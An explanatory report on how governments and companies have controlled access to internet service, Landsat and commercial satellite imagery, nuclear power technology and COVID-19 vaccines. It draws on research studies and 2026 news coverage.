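Universal-service policies are meant to cover the difference between what a connection costs and what it earns. The government can require a company to serve everyone and let it cover the losses with profits from areas that are cheaper to serve, or it can pay for the unprofitable connections directly. The United States does some of both. Since the 1990s, telephone companies have paid into a fund that supports rural networks, schools, libraries and poor households, and they usually pass the charge on to their customers.

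Subsidies for users can work quickly, but only while the funding lasts. A federal programme that took $30 a month off internet bills enrolled about 23 million American households before its money ran out in 2024. Some already had a connection, so the programme brought fewer than 23 million online. Building networks takes longer. Congress approved $42 billion for broadband construction in 2021, but the programme had not connected any homes by the end of 2024. In poor countries, where the need is greatest, universal-service funds collect less money and have often left much of it unspent.

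Satellites make remote places easier to serve, because a satellite that passes over a city also passes over the villages around it. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite internet service, had more than 9 million customers by the end of 2025, equal to less than half a percent of the number of people who are offline. Customers need a terminal that can cost hundreds of dollars, and the satellites can serve only a limited number of people in one area. Starlink is therefore most useful to people who can afford it but have no cable connection, or to a school or clinic that can share one connection.

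### Shutdowns

Governments both fund internet access and restrict it. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and almost all of the Egyptian internet went offline for about five days. The providers owned the equipment but needed government licences to operate. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, with the most in Myanmar and India.

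A government can also lower the quality of the service, as the Pentagon did with GPS. India cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. When it allowed mobile data again in January 2020, it limited users to slow 2G connections, and it did not restore 4G until February 2021. Encryption makes it harder to block one page without blocking the whole website, so some governments block far more content than they object to.

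Satellite internet lets people bypass national providers, and Iranians have used smuggled Starlink terminals during blackouts. But their access depends on a foreign company that decides where the service works. In 2022, SpaceX refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

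## What happened to satellite images under public and private control?

Landsat, a US satellite imaging programme, has been under both public and private control. The government started it in 1972, a private company called EOSAT took over in 1985, and the government took it back in stages between 1992 and 2001. Comparing Landsat's prices and use before and after each change gives better evidence about the effects of ownership than comparing GPS with the internet, because those two differ in many other ways.

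The government paid for the satellites throughout, and contractors built them. Each image, or scene, covers a block of land about 115 miles on each side. The images can show a forest shrinking or a city spreading, but not a car or a tank. Governments also had images sharp enough to show a tank, but they kept those secret for decades before anyone could buy them.

### The price of a Landsat scene

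Landsat images were on sale from the start. A digital scene cost $200 in 1979, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps the archive. The government began raising prices in the early 1980s to recover more of its costs, and in 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialise the programme. Supporters hoped a company would find more customers and eventually pay for its own satellites.

EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes Aircraft and RCA, won the contract. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) puts EOSAT's price at $4,400 a scene. EOSAT barred buyers from sharing the images. The USGS prices for 1979 and 1995 imply a more than ninefold rise after inflation, though part of the increase paid for a better sensor, which showed details of about 30 metres rather than 80.

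Copying a scene onto another tape cost a small fraction of the $4,400 price, so the price and the ban on sharing kept out people EOSAT could have served for almost nothing. The 1984 law also required EOSAT to treat all buyers alike, which made it hard to charge a university less than an oil company. John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told USGS that for years his graduate students built their work around a single image because they could not afford more. EOSAT also had little reason to photograph places that nobody had ordered, which left gaps in the archive that later price cuts could not fill.

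EOSAT is an imperfect test of private control, because it sold images from satellites that the government had paid for and it relied on federal subsidies. Congress decided in 1992 to return the programme to the government, and the terms of access then improved in steps:

| Period | Seller | Price of a digital scene | Could buyers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | US government | $200 | Yes |
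| 1985–1995 | EOSAT | About $4,400 | No |
| From 1995 | Government and EOSAT, in transition | $2,500 | Yes, among scientists |
| From 1999 | US government, for the new Landsat 7 | $600 | Yes |
| Since 2008 | US government | Free | Yes |

The government therefore charged for images for about 20 years in total, before and after EOSAT. Public ownership allowed it to make the images free, but officials still had to decide to give up the revenue.

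According to USGS, the archive supplied 53 scenes a day when users had to pay and 5,775 a day once the images were free. Even if all 53 had sold for $600 each, they would have brought in only $11.6 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of building and launching a satellite.

The number of people using the images probably grew by much less than a hundredfold, because a user who would buy one good scene at $600 may download hundreds for free to follow one place over time. That is still an important improvement in access, since scientists had never really been able to study all the images of one location before.

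The internet also helped, by making it practical to give images away. USGS used to send them out on tapes, so even a free image would have cost money to copy and mail. Barb Ryan, one of the two officials who signed the new policy, saw that the Web could distribute the archive worldwide. But the Web had not produced the increase while the images cost money. It had been in public use for about 15 years by then, and demand was still only 53 scenes a day. A fault in 2003 had also left stripes of missing data across Landsat 7's images, which made them harder to sell, so USGS had less revenue to lose by making them free.

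### Who gained from cheaper images

Nagaraj and colleagues studied the earlier change, in 1995, when the price fell and scientists could start sharing images. They collected about 24,000 publications from 1975 to 2005 that used or mentioned Landsat, and identified the part of the Earth each one covered from place names in its title and abstract. The number of publications per year grew quickly until 1985, stalled under EOSAT, and grew quickly again after 1995.

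Other things also changed in 1995, so the researchers looked for places that the reform should have affected more. Because of technical faults and clouds, some blocks of land had many good images by 1985 and others had few. If the terms of access were holding research back, better terms should have helped most where there were many images. The researchers compared blocks with above-median coverage with the rest, before and after the change. By this measure, the reform tripled the number of publications per block and increased the number of highly cited ones sixfold, both from very low levels. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about half.

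The Web reached most scientists at about the same time, but it probably doesn't explain the result. Publications in earth and environmental science as a whole show no break around 1995, and Landsat research grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in the field. This evidence does less to rule out the effect of cheaper computers and better image-processing software, which would have helped Landsat research in particular, and most of all in places with many images. The estimates may include some of that effect.

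Most of the growth came from scientists with less money, at universities outside the world's top 50 and in countries outside the high-income group. Teams with no earlier Landsat user introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for teams that had one. Outside the United States, newcomers also worked closer to home. They were on average 3,196 km from the new places they studied, while established users would have been an estimated 5,799 km away. One group in China used Landsat to study freshwater snails that spread a parasitic disease in Sichuan, a subject Western scientists might have ignored. These comparisons are descriptive, and science in China and several other countries was growing quickly anyway.

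Companies benefited as well. In *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022), Nagaraj examined gold exploration, where geologists use satellite images to find faults and other features that suggest where to drill. NASA obtained usable images of different regions at different times, partly because of technical failures and cloud, so Nagaraj could compare regions that already had a clear image with regions that did not yet have one. Landsat images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries and raised the share made by small, newer exploration companies from about 10% to 25%. Large mining companies could already pay for their own surveys, so the public images helped their smaller rivals more.

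The images in the gold study were public but not free. A few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is a minor expense for a company planning to drill, but it could stop a graduate student from buying the images. A modest charge may therefore do little harm to commercial use but much more to research.

### Detailed images for paying customers

An image is most useful to an army when it shows fine detail. A car fills less than a tenth of one pixel in an image with 10-metre pixels, but it fills about 90 pixels at 30 centimetres.

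Governments and companies both helped end the secrecy around detailed images. Naval Gazing (2025), a blog on military history, says the French SPOT satellites began supplying 10-metre images to commercial customers in the mid-1980s. SPOT was largely a state project. In the mid-1990s Russia was short of cash and sold images with a resolution of about a metre from its film-return satellites. In 2000 the American company Space Imaging began selling 0.8-metre images from its Ikonos satellite, and the commercial market grew rapidly.

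The companies also made images far more frequent. Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how investigators have used such images. Airwars, a group that monitors harm to civilians, used Planet's images to help identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for the 2023 attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, news organisations used commercial images to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this.

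Access to commercial satellite images is much wider than access was under government secrecy, but narrower than access to Landsat images. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for a single image, which a newspaper can afford more easily than a village council. Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, worries that people now need expensive images to have their accounts of civilian harm believed. Governments can pay for public access, as Norway did in 2020 when it bought rights that let anyone view Planet's images of tropical forests for free.

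### Licences and contracts

Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate imaging satellites. Under the licence, the government can order a company to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. Constitutional protections for the press offer little defence against such an order because it goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper.

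According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. It has had easier ways to restrict images. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, puts the price at more than $1.9 million for the initial coverage. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could take one-metre images, so the contract kept commercial images of Afghanistan at that resolution from everyone else.

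The US government can also limit how detailed commercial satellite images are, much as it once limited the accuracy of civilian GPS. In 1996, Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which stopped American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. New Space Economy (2026) notes that governments can also restrict how quickly images are delivered, since an image that arrives within minutes has different uses from one that arrives later.

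In 2020 the US government narrowed its powers to restrict satellite images because foreign satellites could supply much of the same material. Any restriction must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". But this limit covers only orders, and the government can still ask companies that depend on its business to restrict images. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that US defence and intelligence work supplies up to 59% of some operators' revenue.

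In March 2025, Ukraine discovered the risk of relying on another government's contract for satellite images. The US government had been buying commercial images and sharing them with Ukraine through a platform run by Maxar, an American satellite company now called Vantor. Washington suspended Ukraine's access when President Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing. *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України* (Коваленко, 2025) reports that Maxar had restored access by 12 March. The interruption was short, but according to CJR it led more governments to ask companies about building systems of their own.

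### The 2026 Middle East restrictions

On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Customers normally received them almost immediately. The delay did not cover Iran itself. Planet did not say whether the US government had requested the delay (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and expanded it to cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) gives 9 March as the date of the notice to customers, while CJR gives 11 March. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

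On 4 April Planet made the delay indefinite and applied it to images going back to 8 March. This time it told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the area. Planet would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor said it had received no such request from Washington and was following its own long-standing policy. Its controls can limit who orders new images or buys old ones, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. It had never given news organisations images of American or allied forces, The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported. Customers of both companies lost access, but only Planet's customers could tell that Washington had asked for the restriction.

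The military argument for some restriction is reasonable. A fresh image of an airbase can show an enemy where aircraft are parked and whether its last attack worked. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would deal with the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite one was needed. He suspected that embarrassing revelations about the war were a bigger reason for the indefinite delay. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

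Other suppliers also limited what the restrictions could achieve. CJR found no evidence in May that Iran had used images from any American company, and found that Iran had its own sources. That month, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. In September, Middle East Monitor's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 soldiers* (2026) reported an American assessment linking Chinese images to the strike. Satellite images can evidently help kill soldiers. Stopping American sales did not end Iran's supply of them, but it may have made Iran's targeting slower or less precise.

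The restrictions affected journalists and aid workers. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even the original four-day delay covered that whole period. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, reports that the restrictions spread well beyond American bases to include Gaza and Lebanon, where they made it harder to identify what kind of building an attack had destroyed and which weapon had hit it.

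In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access to its images after nearly four months. But on 28 August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) reported that journalists were still cut off from images of Iran and Gaza. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access to Planet's images as only partially restored by November.

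Neither Abdel-Ghani's article nor Militarnyi's dates a new American request to November, though several reports that month gave the impression of a new round and Abdel-Ghani wrote of "new pressures" on the companies. Both articles drew on a New York Times opinion project about restrictions over the whole year. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) still described American companies as limiting access at the government's request.

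As of early December 2026, American companies sell some images of the region and withhold others, and outsiders cannot easily tell where the limits are. The government is not known to have issued a formal shutter-control order. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate companies that work with the government. Such regulation could give the government more control over what these companies sell to other customers.

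### The public images that stayed available

While the American companies held back their images, anyone could still download free images from Copernicus, the European Union's publicly funded Earth observation programme. Its Sentinel-1 satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and its Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images with pixels as small as 10 metres.

Journalists made heavy use of images from the Sentinel satellites, which are part of the EU's Copernicus programme. Bellingcat, an investigative group, used Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. In May, Reuters used images from three types of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon.

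Iranian state-affiliated media published 128 satellite images of damaged American bases, and The Washington Post checked 109 of them against public images from Sentinel-2, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). The newspaper also used older Planet images in its investigation, which found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The Sentinel-2 images were sharp enough to test whether Iran's images were genuine, but the reporters needed more detailed ones to see what had been hit.

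European governments could also change their policy of openness. Kelevitch reports that by 13 July the EU's export-control system had delayed some images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. Export controls normally apply to companies' sales, so this probably did not affect Copernicus's free images. But the delay shows that switching from an American supplier to a European one may not be enough to escape American influence.

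Some governments want their own satellites for this reason, as they did with navigation. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres, and the American government cannot switch them off. But a Finnish company helped make them, so the Emirates still depends partly on foreign technology and export rules. Common Space, a non-profit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers. It would need to raise the money without depending on any government and base itself in a country outside American control.

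Landsat may return to private control. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take it over. The existing archive could remain free if they did, but the terms for new images would depend on the government's contract with them.

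## Why did nuclear power reach so few countries?

In January 2026, 31 countries had working nuclear power reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026). Bangladesh connected its first reactor to the grid in November, which should make 32. More than half of the world's people live in these countries, because they include China, India and the United States, but most small and poor countries have no reactors. South Africa is the only African country that does. The United States, China, France and Russia have 245 of the 415 reactors. Some countries without reactors buy nuclear electricity from their neighbours, as Italy does from France.

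Since the 1940s, governments have decided who may have nuclear technology, even where private companies build and run the power stations. They shared much more of it than the list of power reactors suggests, but they held back the parts most useful for making bombs.

### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Most reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Reactor fuel is usually 3% to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Enrichment raises the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter uranium-235 from uranium-238.

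The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves 175, of which 4% are uranium-235, enough for a reactor. Removing another 167 leaves 8 atoms, of which 7 are uranium-235, close to bomb grade. The last atoms are harder to remove, but a plant that has made reactor fuel has done about two-thirds of the work needed for a bomb.

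Plutonium is another route to a bomb. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can chemically extract from the used fuel. The extracted plutonium can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Nicholas Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that even light-water reactors, by far the most common type in power stations, produce plutonium that can be used this way.

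A country that buys its fuel and never reprocesses it gets electricity but no material for a bomb. Suppliers could therefore sell reactors while refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. Inspections offer weaker protection for those plants. Henry Sokolski, a critic of nuclear exports, warns that states can hide such plants, and that even a declared plant could make bomb material before inspectors noticed.

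### From state monopoly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the US Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of almost all the country's reactors and bomb material. It also stopped the government from sharing nuclear technology with other countries, including Britain, which had helped develop the wartime bomb. The US monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Britain tested its own in 1952, and in 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to connect a power reactor to a grid.

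By then the United States had changed its policy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan for nuclear states to supply nuclear material to an international agency for civilian use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own and run reactors under licence, and let the government sign cooperation agreements with other countries. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

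The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, which are inspections and records meant to show that nobody has diverted material to weapons. It never became the main supplier that Eisenhower had described, because governments preferred to make their own deals. American officials also saw exports as a source of influence. In a 1957 report cited by Miller, the National Security Council argued that the American lead in civilian technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards.

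*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Governments mostly helped their allies and countries that shared their enemies, and democracies also favoured other democracies. A country's foreign policy therefore strongly affected how much help it got.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the exchange into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to exchanging equipment and knowledge. The article does not oblige any country to make a particular sale. It does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, and Iran has cited it to defend its enrichment programme.

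Suppliers readily provided training, fuel and research reactors, which are small and produce no electricity for the grid. More than 50 countries use about 220 research reactors, some of them to make medical isotopes, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Some countries, including Ghana, Jamaica and Peru, have had a research reactor but never a nuclear power station.

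In the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Miller judges that it at least partly succeeded each time. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes later American deals that went further, requiring the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel altogether. The Emirates now has four large reactors, so giving up fuel-making did not prevent it from getting nuclear power.

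### India's 1974 test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use them peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards.

The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to require safeguards on exports and to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any they had built themselves. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

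India refused these terms and went without most foreign supply until the group exempted it in 2008. It built its own reactors, most of them small. Its 21 operating reactors have a combined capacity of 7,550 megawatts (MW), compared with 25,609 MW from South Korea's 26. The restrictions probably explain part of this gap, though India was also poorer and had little good uranium ore.

### Did civilian aid spread nuclear weapons?

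In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so it is hard to tell whether the help led to the weapons programme.

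Miller studied power stations specifically, using annual data on each country from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51% of those years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. The difference comes from only four new programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running when its programme began, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

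Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build both power stations and bombs. After Miller controlled for this, countries with nuclear energy had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Nuclear energy also made little difference to whether weapons programmes succeeded. Miller examined 17 programmes, and four of the nine in countries with nuclear energy produced a bomb, compared with three of the eight in countries without it.

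Miller argues that a power programme makes a secret weapons programme riskier. The power programme attracts inspectors and spies, and sanctions could cut off its imported fuel and equipment. Israel and North Korea built their bombs without nuclear power stations. In 1983 the CIA thought an Iraqi bomb depended heavily on obtaining a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely in secret.

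Both researchers could be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann included research reactors and training, which Miller left out. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so the help that suppliers gave most freely may have been riskier than the power stations that few countries got. Miller attributes his result in large part to safeguards and export rules, so it does not show that they were unnecessary.

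### France, the United States and Russia

After the oil shock of 1973, the French government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered a few standard designs in large batches and could borrow cheaply because the state backed it. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990.

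American utilities, most of them private, bought reactors in many designs and cancelled more than 100 orders as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. They still own the world's largest fleet, but France has about three times as much nuclear capacity per person. State ownership explains only part of this difference, because France also had little coal, oil or gas of its own, while American utilities had cheap alternatives.

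| | France | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main operator | EDF, owned by the state | Mostly private utilities | Rosatom, a state corporation |
| Reactors at home, January 2026 | 57 | 94 | 36 |
| Share of national electricity | About two-thirds | Just under a fifth | Just under a fifth |
| Cost of a recent project | Flamanville 3: about €13 billion for 1,600 MW | Vogtle 3 and 4: about $35 billion for 2,200 MW | Rooppur, in Bangladesh: $12.65 billion contract for 2,400 MW |
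| Foreign countries running its designs | About 4 | About 12 | About 12 |

The costs are not fully comparable, because the Vogtle figure includes financing and the Rooppur figure is a contract price. But Flamanville cost about four times its original budget and opened 12 years late, so state ownership did not keep French reactors cheap.

American companies sold most of their foreign reactors decades ago, mainly to Western Europe and East Asia, often with loans from the US government. State companies now dominate the market. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94% of the reactors that started construction over the past decade, many of them in China, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Four countries have started up their first power reactor this century, and all four bought it from a state-controlled company. Iran, Belarus and Bangladesh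 bought theirs from Russia, and the United Arab Emirates bought its from South Korea.

Russia's main advantage is that it provides the financing. Bangladesh signed the Rooppur contract in 2015, and Russia lent it about 90% of the price. World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the first of two reactors began supplying 350 MW on 17 November and that regular commercial supply is to follow a ten-month trial.

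Interest rates matter because almost all the cost of nuclear power comes before the first sale of electricity. If Rooppur runs 90% of the time and Bangladesh repays the full $12.65 billion over 30 years, the repayments come to about 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at 4% interest and about 7.1 cents at 10%. Neither figure includes fuel or staff. A government willing to lend at low interest can therefore make a reactor affordable even if the construction cost stays the same.

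In Turkey, Rosatom is financing and building the four-reactor Akkuyu station, which it will also own and run. Turkey has agreed to buy part of the electricity at a fixed price. Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026) reported that the station should eventually meet about a tenth of Turkey's electricity needs. By mid-November, Rosatom hoped to start loading fuel in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026).

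Under these arrangements, a foreign government can withdraw access because the customer depends on it alone for fuel, parts and credit. Miller notes that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes. Ukraine escaped this dependence by switching its Soviet-designed reactors to American-made fuel, but developing and testing the new fuel took years.

### Four explanations for narrow access

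Security controls do much more to explain which countries can make nuclear fuel than which have nuclear power stations. These controls held back India, and sanctions have held back Iran. But more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, Thailand and Venezuela, signed agreements covering nuclear power and never started building a power reactor, so something other than security controls stopped them.

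For poor countries, the main obstacle was probably money. In 2025 Lassina Zerbo, who chairs Rwanda's atomic energy board, said that no African country was financially ready to build a nuclear power station immediately (quoted in Abayomi, 2026, *World Bank Funding Shift Opens Door for Africa's Small Nuclear Plants*). Pakistan is also poor but has six reactors; it had Chinese loans and a government determined to build them.

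A country also needs a large enough grid. Reactors sometimes shut down without warning, and the rest of the grid has to replace the lost power within seconds. Engineers commonly advise that no single unit should exceed about 10% of a grid's capacity, so one of Rooppur's 1,200 MW reactors needs a grid of about 12,000 MW. Most African grids are much smaller. Connections to neighbouring countries' grids can solve the problem, as they do for Slovenia, which has a single 696 MW reactor.

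Small modular reactors, which factories would make in sections, are meant to fit weaker grids. Abayomi gives a typical size of about 50 MW, but Rwanda signed an agreement in May 2026 for a design that produces about 300 MW. Rwanda's entire generating capacity was around 400 MW in 2024. A 300 MW reactor would be too big for Rwanda unless its grid grows several times over or it can share the power with its neighbours.

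Public opposition mattered mostly in richer democracies. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a reactor they had already built, and Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl accident. The anti-nuclear group WISE (2026) counts five places that have abandoned their programmes: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan. Public opposition was not the main cause in every case. Lithuania agreed to close its Soviet-built reactors to join the European Union, and Kazakhstan's voters approved a new nuclear power station in 2024.

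Cost and grid size explain most of the absence of nuclear power in poor countries, while opposition and cheaper alternatives explain more of it in rich ones. Private firms could not easily have solved the cost problem, because investors want a high interest rate to lend to a poor government for 30 years, and a high rate makes the reactor unaffordable.

### The World Bank's change of policy

The World Bank lends to poorer countries on better terms than they can usually get from private lenders, but for about six decades it refused to finance nuclear power. It dropped this policy in June 2025 and signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA. The Bank planned to start by helping countries extend the lives of existing reactors, improve their grids and prepare for small modular reactors.

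In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the World Bank's president had made nuclear finance a priority, according to IANS's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority* (2026). The Inter-American Development Bank signed its own agreement with the IAEA the same month (World Nuclear News, *Inter-American Development Bank and IAEA sign nuclear energy MoU*, 2026). If these banks lend for reactors, buyers could choose a supplier without relying on its government for credit, which would weaken Russia's main advantage.

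So far, more reactors have been planned than financed. In July 2026, Abayomi wrote that Africa's small-reactor projects still needed a lender. African governments hope to have about 15,000 MW of nuclear power by the mid-2030s, but the World Nuclear Association's main forecast is only 1,000 MW each for Ghana and Nigeria by 2038. Rooppur took 11 years from contract to first electricity. At that pace, a country that signed a contract in 2027 would get its first nuclear electricity in 2038.

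## Did public funding bring vaccines to poorer countries?

Poor countries got COVID-19 vaccines last, even though governments paid for much of the research behind them. This happened even though a dose of vaccine costs far less than a power station and needs a refrigerator rather than a national grid. On 8 December 2021, a year after the first injection outside a trial, about 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

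### Why vaccines are dual-use

Armies fund vaccines because disease can disable soldiers and an enemy might spread it deliberately. In 2011 the Pentagon agency DARPA began investing in vaccines made from genetic material through its ADEPT programme. Tom Kalil, a former White House official, told Haddad that many other agencies doubted the investment was worthwhile. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced $72 million in pre-pandemic Pentagon funding to the companies CureVac and Moderna. Russia's defence ministry later supported trials of the Sputnik V vaccine.

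The risk of misuse became clearer in 2018, when Canadian scientists looking for a safer smallpox vaccine reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Critics warned that similar methods could recreate smallpox.

The danger is in the research, however, and nobody can turn a finished vaccine into a weapon. Governments therefore had much weaker security reasons to restrict vaccines than to restrict reactor fuel. When they held back COVID-19 doses, they did so mainly to vaccinate their own citizens first.

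### Smallpox and polio

Smallpox was still killing an estimated two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. National health services did most of the vaccinating. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses, and the United States sent money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million.

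Rich countries had two reasons to help that they lacked in 2021. They already had enough smallpox vaccine for themselves, and eradication would let them stop vaccinating. Military interest in smallpox continued during the campaign, and the Soviet Union was secretly producing the virus as a weapon.

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, led the work on polio. It raised money from millions of small donors and paid for Jonas Salk's research and for a 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million children. Salk said on television that the vaccine had no patent and compared patenting it to patenting the sun. The foundation's lawyers had looked into a patent and expected an application to fail. Several private companies could make the vaccine from the start, including Cutter Laboratories, which sold batches containing live virus in 1955.

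American children got Salk's vaccine within months, but polio still paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988, mostly in poor countries. The lack of a patent evidently wasn't enough to get the vaccine to those countries. Most had no routine vaccination programmes until governments and the WHO began building them in the 1970s.

### Who paid for the COVID-19 vaccines and who received them

Alonso Ruiz, Bezruki and colleagues (2024), in *Which roads lead to access?*, compared 14 vaccines that at least two countries used. They found public funding behind 12 of them. Their study supplies the prices and destinations below, except for Corbevax, which it did not cover:

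| Vaccine | Main funders of development | Owner and licences | Average price per dose | Where doses went, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | UK government, EU, charities | Oxford University; licensed to AstraZeneca, and for poorer countries to the Serum Institute of India | $3 to $5.55 | 69% to lower-middle-income countries, mostly India |
| Moderna | US government, investors | Moderna | $40 in high-income countries, $29 in upper-middle-income ones | 72% to high-income countries |
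| Pfizer–BioNTech | The companies, German government | The two companies | $21 in high-income countries, about $11 in middle-income ones | 61% to high-income countries |
| Sinopharm | Chinese state company | Sinopharm; foreign partners mostly bottled it | $36 in high-income countries, $20 in upper-middle-income ones | 73% of recorded doses to lower-middle-income countries |
| Sinovac | Private investors | Sinovac; foreign partners mostly bottled it | $15 to $27 in middle-income countries | 59% of recorded doses to lower-middle-income countries |
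| Sputnik V | Russian government | State institute; agreements with 39 manufacturers | Almost $20, after a promise of under $10 | Small volumes, mostly to middle-income countries |
| Abdala and Soberana 2 | Cuban state | State research centres | Not available | Cuba, with exports to Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela |
| Corbevax | American charities; Indian government for production | Unpatented; non-exclusive licences to several manufacturers | About $2 to the Indian government | Almost all to India |

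These figures are incomplete. The vaccine is unknown for 41% of the doses delivered worldwide, and the data leave out doses that China, Russia and Cuba gave their own people. The average prices come from the few contracts that became public. Moderna's average of $40, for example, is far above the $15.25 that the US government paid for its first order.

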